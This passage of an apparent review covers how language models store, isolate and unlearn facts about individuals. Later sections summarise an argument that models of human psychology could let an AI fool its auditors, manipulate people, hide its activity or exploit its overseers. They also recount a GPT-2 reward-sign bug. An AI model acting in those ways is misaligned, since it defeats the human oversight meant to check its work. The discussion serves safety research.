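A model can also store facts internally, as long as they end up in a known place. The simplest way to arrange this is to let some training texts change only certain neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this with children's stories rather than facts about people. The training data included 100 stories repeated 128 times each, so that the model would memorise them, and 20,000 stories that appeared once. The repeated stories could change one set of neurons, and the other stories could change a different set.

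This failed in two ways. The model became worse at predicting new stories, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated ones. Removing the memorising neurons then made its predictions even worse, because the two sets of neurons had worked together throughout training and come to depend on each other, even though they had never trained on the same stories.

Memorization sinks avoid the strict division. Every story trains a shared set of neurons, which made up 70% of the total in the main experiment. Each story also activates its own fixed selection of the remaining neurons, the sinks. Training on other stories keeps overwriting a story's exact wording in the shared neurons, while patterns common to all the stories build up there. The wording survives in the story's own sinks because they face less of this interference. Once the sinks can predict the wording, the shared neurons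 learn little from that story except general patterns.

With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the memorised stories rose from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In larger tests on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorised and new stories. Much of the memorised text therefore remained in the shared neurons.

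The same researchers later moved from stories to Wikipedia articles. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), they gave each of about 6 million articles its own set of sinks in a model with 1 billion parameters. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. To "unlearn" an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article, then compared the result with a model retrained without the original article.

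The new design closely matched the retrained model. It lost most of the facts that the retrained model had lost and kept the facts that other articles also stated. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged these shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts unique to the article. On four general benchmarks, the new design averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model 55.5%.

Some facts appeared in only one article, yet the model retrained without that article still got them right. As with deletion, related articles can be enough for the model to infer them.

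Switching off an article's sinks also leaves the weights unchanged. The article's title determines which sinks it uses, so anyone with the weights and the title could switch them back on. A developer could set the sinks to zero permanently, but articles share them. Two articles have 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common on average. Permanently deleting 50 articles would erase about 47% of the pool (1 − 0.9875⁵⁰), so a developer using this version of the design could make only a few permanent deletions before damaging most other articles.

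In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) separate rare knowledge from common knowledge. A small "anchor" model is always active, and a large bank of extra parameters is divided into blocks for different topics. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups, split each group into 16 more, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups. For each question, the system fetches only the blocks for the matching groups. A block changes only when the model trains on text about that block's topic, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite rare facts stored there.

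Their clearest test was on atomic numbers. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time for the elements that appear least often in the training data. Adding about 10% more parameters from the bank raised this to 83%.

Pouransari and colleagues give Albert Einstein's date of birth as an example of a detail that a phone assistant does not need in its main memory. But their design separates facts by how often they appear, so facts about people can end up in either the anchor or the bank. Often-repeated facts about Einstein may stay in the anchor, while rare facts about chemical elements go into the bank with Maria's. A developer also could not delete only Maria's facts by deleting a block, since even the smallest groups contain about 49,000 documents on average.

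### Leaving people out of the training data

None of these experiments removes individuals from the pretraining data and measures what happens to general knowledge. The retraining comparison by Ghosal and colleagues comes closest, but it removes articles on all kinds of subjects. Removing Maria's article would also still leave every mention of her in articles about her brother, her university and her field. Borkar and colleagues retrained without certain people's email addresses, but measured only the effect on other addresses.

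Training a model not to store facts about individuals may make it worse in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to recall, so a model that never read about individuals might be worse at recalling facts in general. In the experiments on memorization sinks, leaving out the repeated stories made the model worse at predicting new ones. However, those experiments used stories, and an LMLM relies much less on recall.

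A direct experiment would be to train three models on different versions of the same text: the original, one with every real person's name replaced by an invented one, and one without any passage that mentions a person. Comparing the models on chemistry, history and everyday reasoning would show whether any loss of ability comes from removing facts about individuals or from removing the other information in those passages. Replacing names would not make the people unrecognisable, since "the physicist who proposed general relativity" still identifies Einstein.

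### Individuals and humans in general

Some researchers want AI systems to know little about people for safety reasons, though their concern is mostly not with individuals. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that safety researchers should prioritise approaches that work well without "human models". In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they use this term for models of what people want or approve of, and of how people think.

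Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an advanced AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts approve the design. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, the approval is good evidence that the design works. If it also has a detailed model of what experts find convincing, they may have approved the design because it was made to look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score is better evidence of understanding if the student studied the subject rather than past papers. They say that human models increase the mutual information between the system's output and the judgement of the people who audit it, which makes the audit less independent.

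They also worry about bugs. A system that pursues the wrong goal because of a bug is probably more dangerous if it can use knowledge of what people value or fear. OpenAI later had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters were told to rate lowest. To do this, it needed a model of what raters disliked, but no facts about any individual.

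A system with a good model of human psychology could also more easily manipulate people or hide its activity from them. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed humans might develop goal-directed parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this last possibility adds only a little risk.

They do not regard the case as settled, because human models are useful. A system has to find out what people want from it, and written specifications usually leave out something important. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain information about them. A transit system is for human passengers, and a set of puzzles reveals something about its designer. A system without human models might also be harder to put to good use, and competitors with human models might outperform it.

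Removing facts about individuals does little to address these concerns. A model that stores no names could still learn from millions of anonymous conversations what flatters people, what frightens them and which mistakes they tend to overlook. A telephone directory, by contrast, identifies many individuals but contains nothing about how they think.

The limited memory models offer some evidence that moving facts about individuals into a database did not noticeably reduce what the models learned about people in general. They were tested on SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, such as how someone is likely to feel or what they will do next. The largest LMLM scored 40.8% and the ordinary model 41.0%. Co-LMLM trained on web text scored 45.2% and its ordinary counterpart 44.0%. None of these models is good at the task, since guessing would give 33.3%.

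That helps anyone who wants to protect Maria's privacy without making the model less useful. But it also means that the knowledge relevant to the safety argument is still in the weights. A system that has never stored anything about Maria could still try to manipulate her using what it knows about people in general and what she reveals in the conversation. Leaving out facts about individuals might make it harder for a system to exploit the habits of the particular people who oversee it, but only until it learned about them while in use.

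Avoiding human models would require a different kind of training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. The limited memory models learned from Wikipedia and other web pages, written mostly by people. Predicting such text rewards a model for learning how those people think, whether or not it learns their names.
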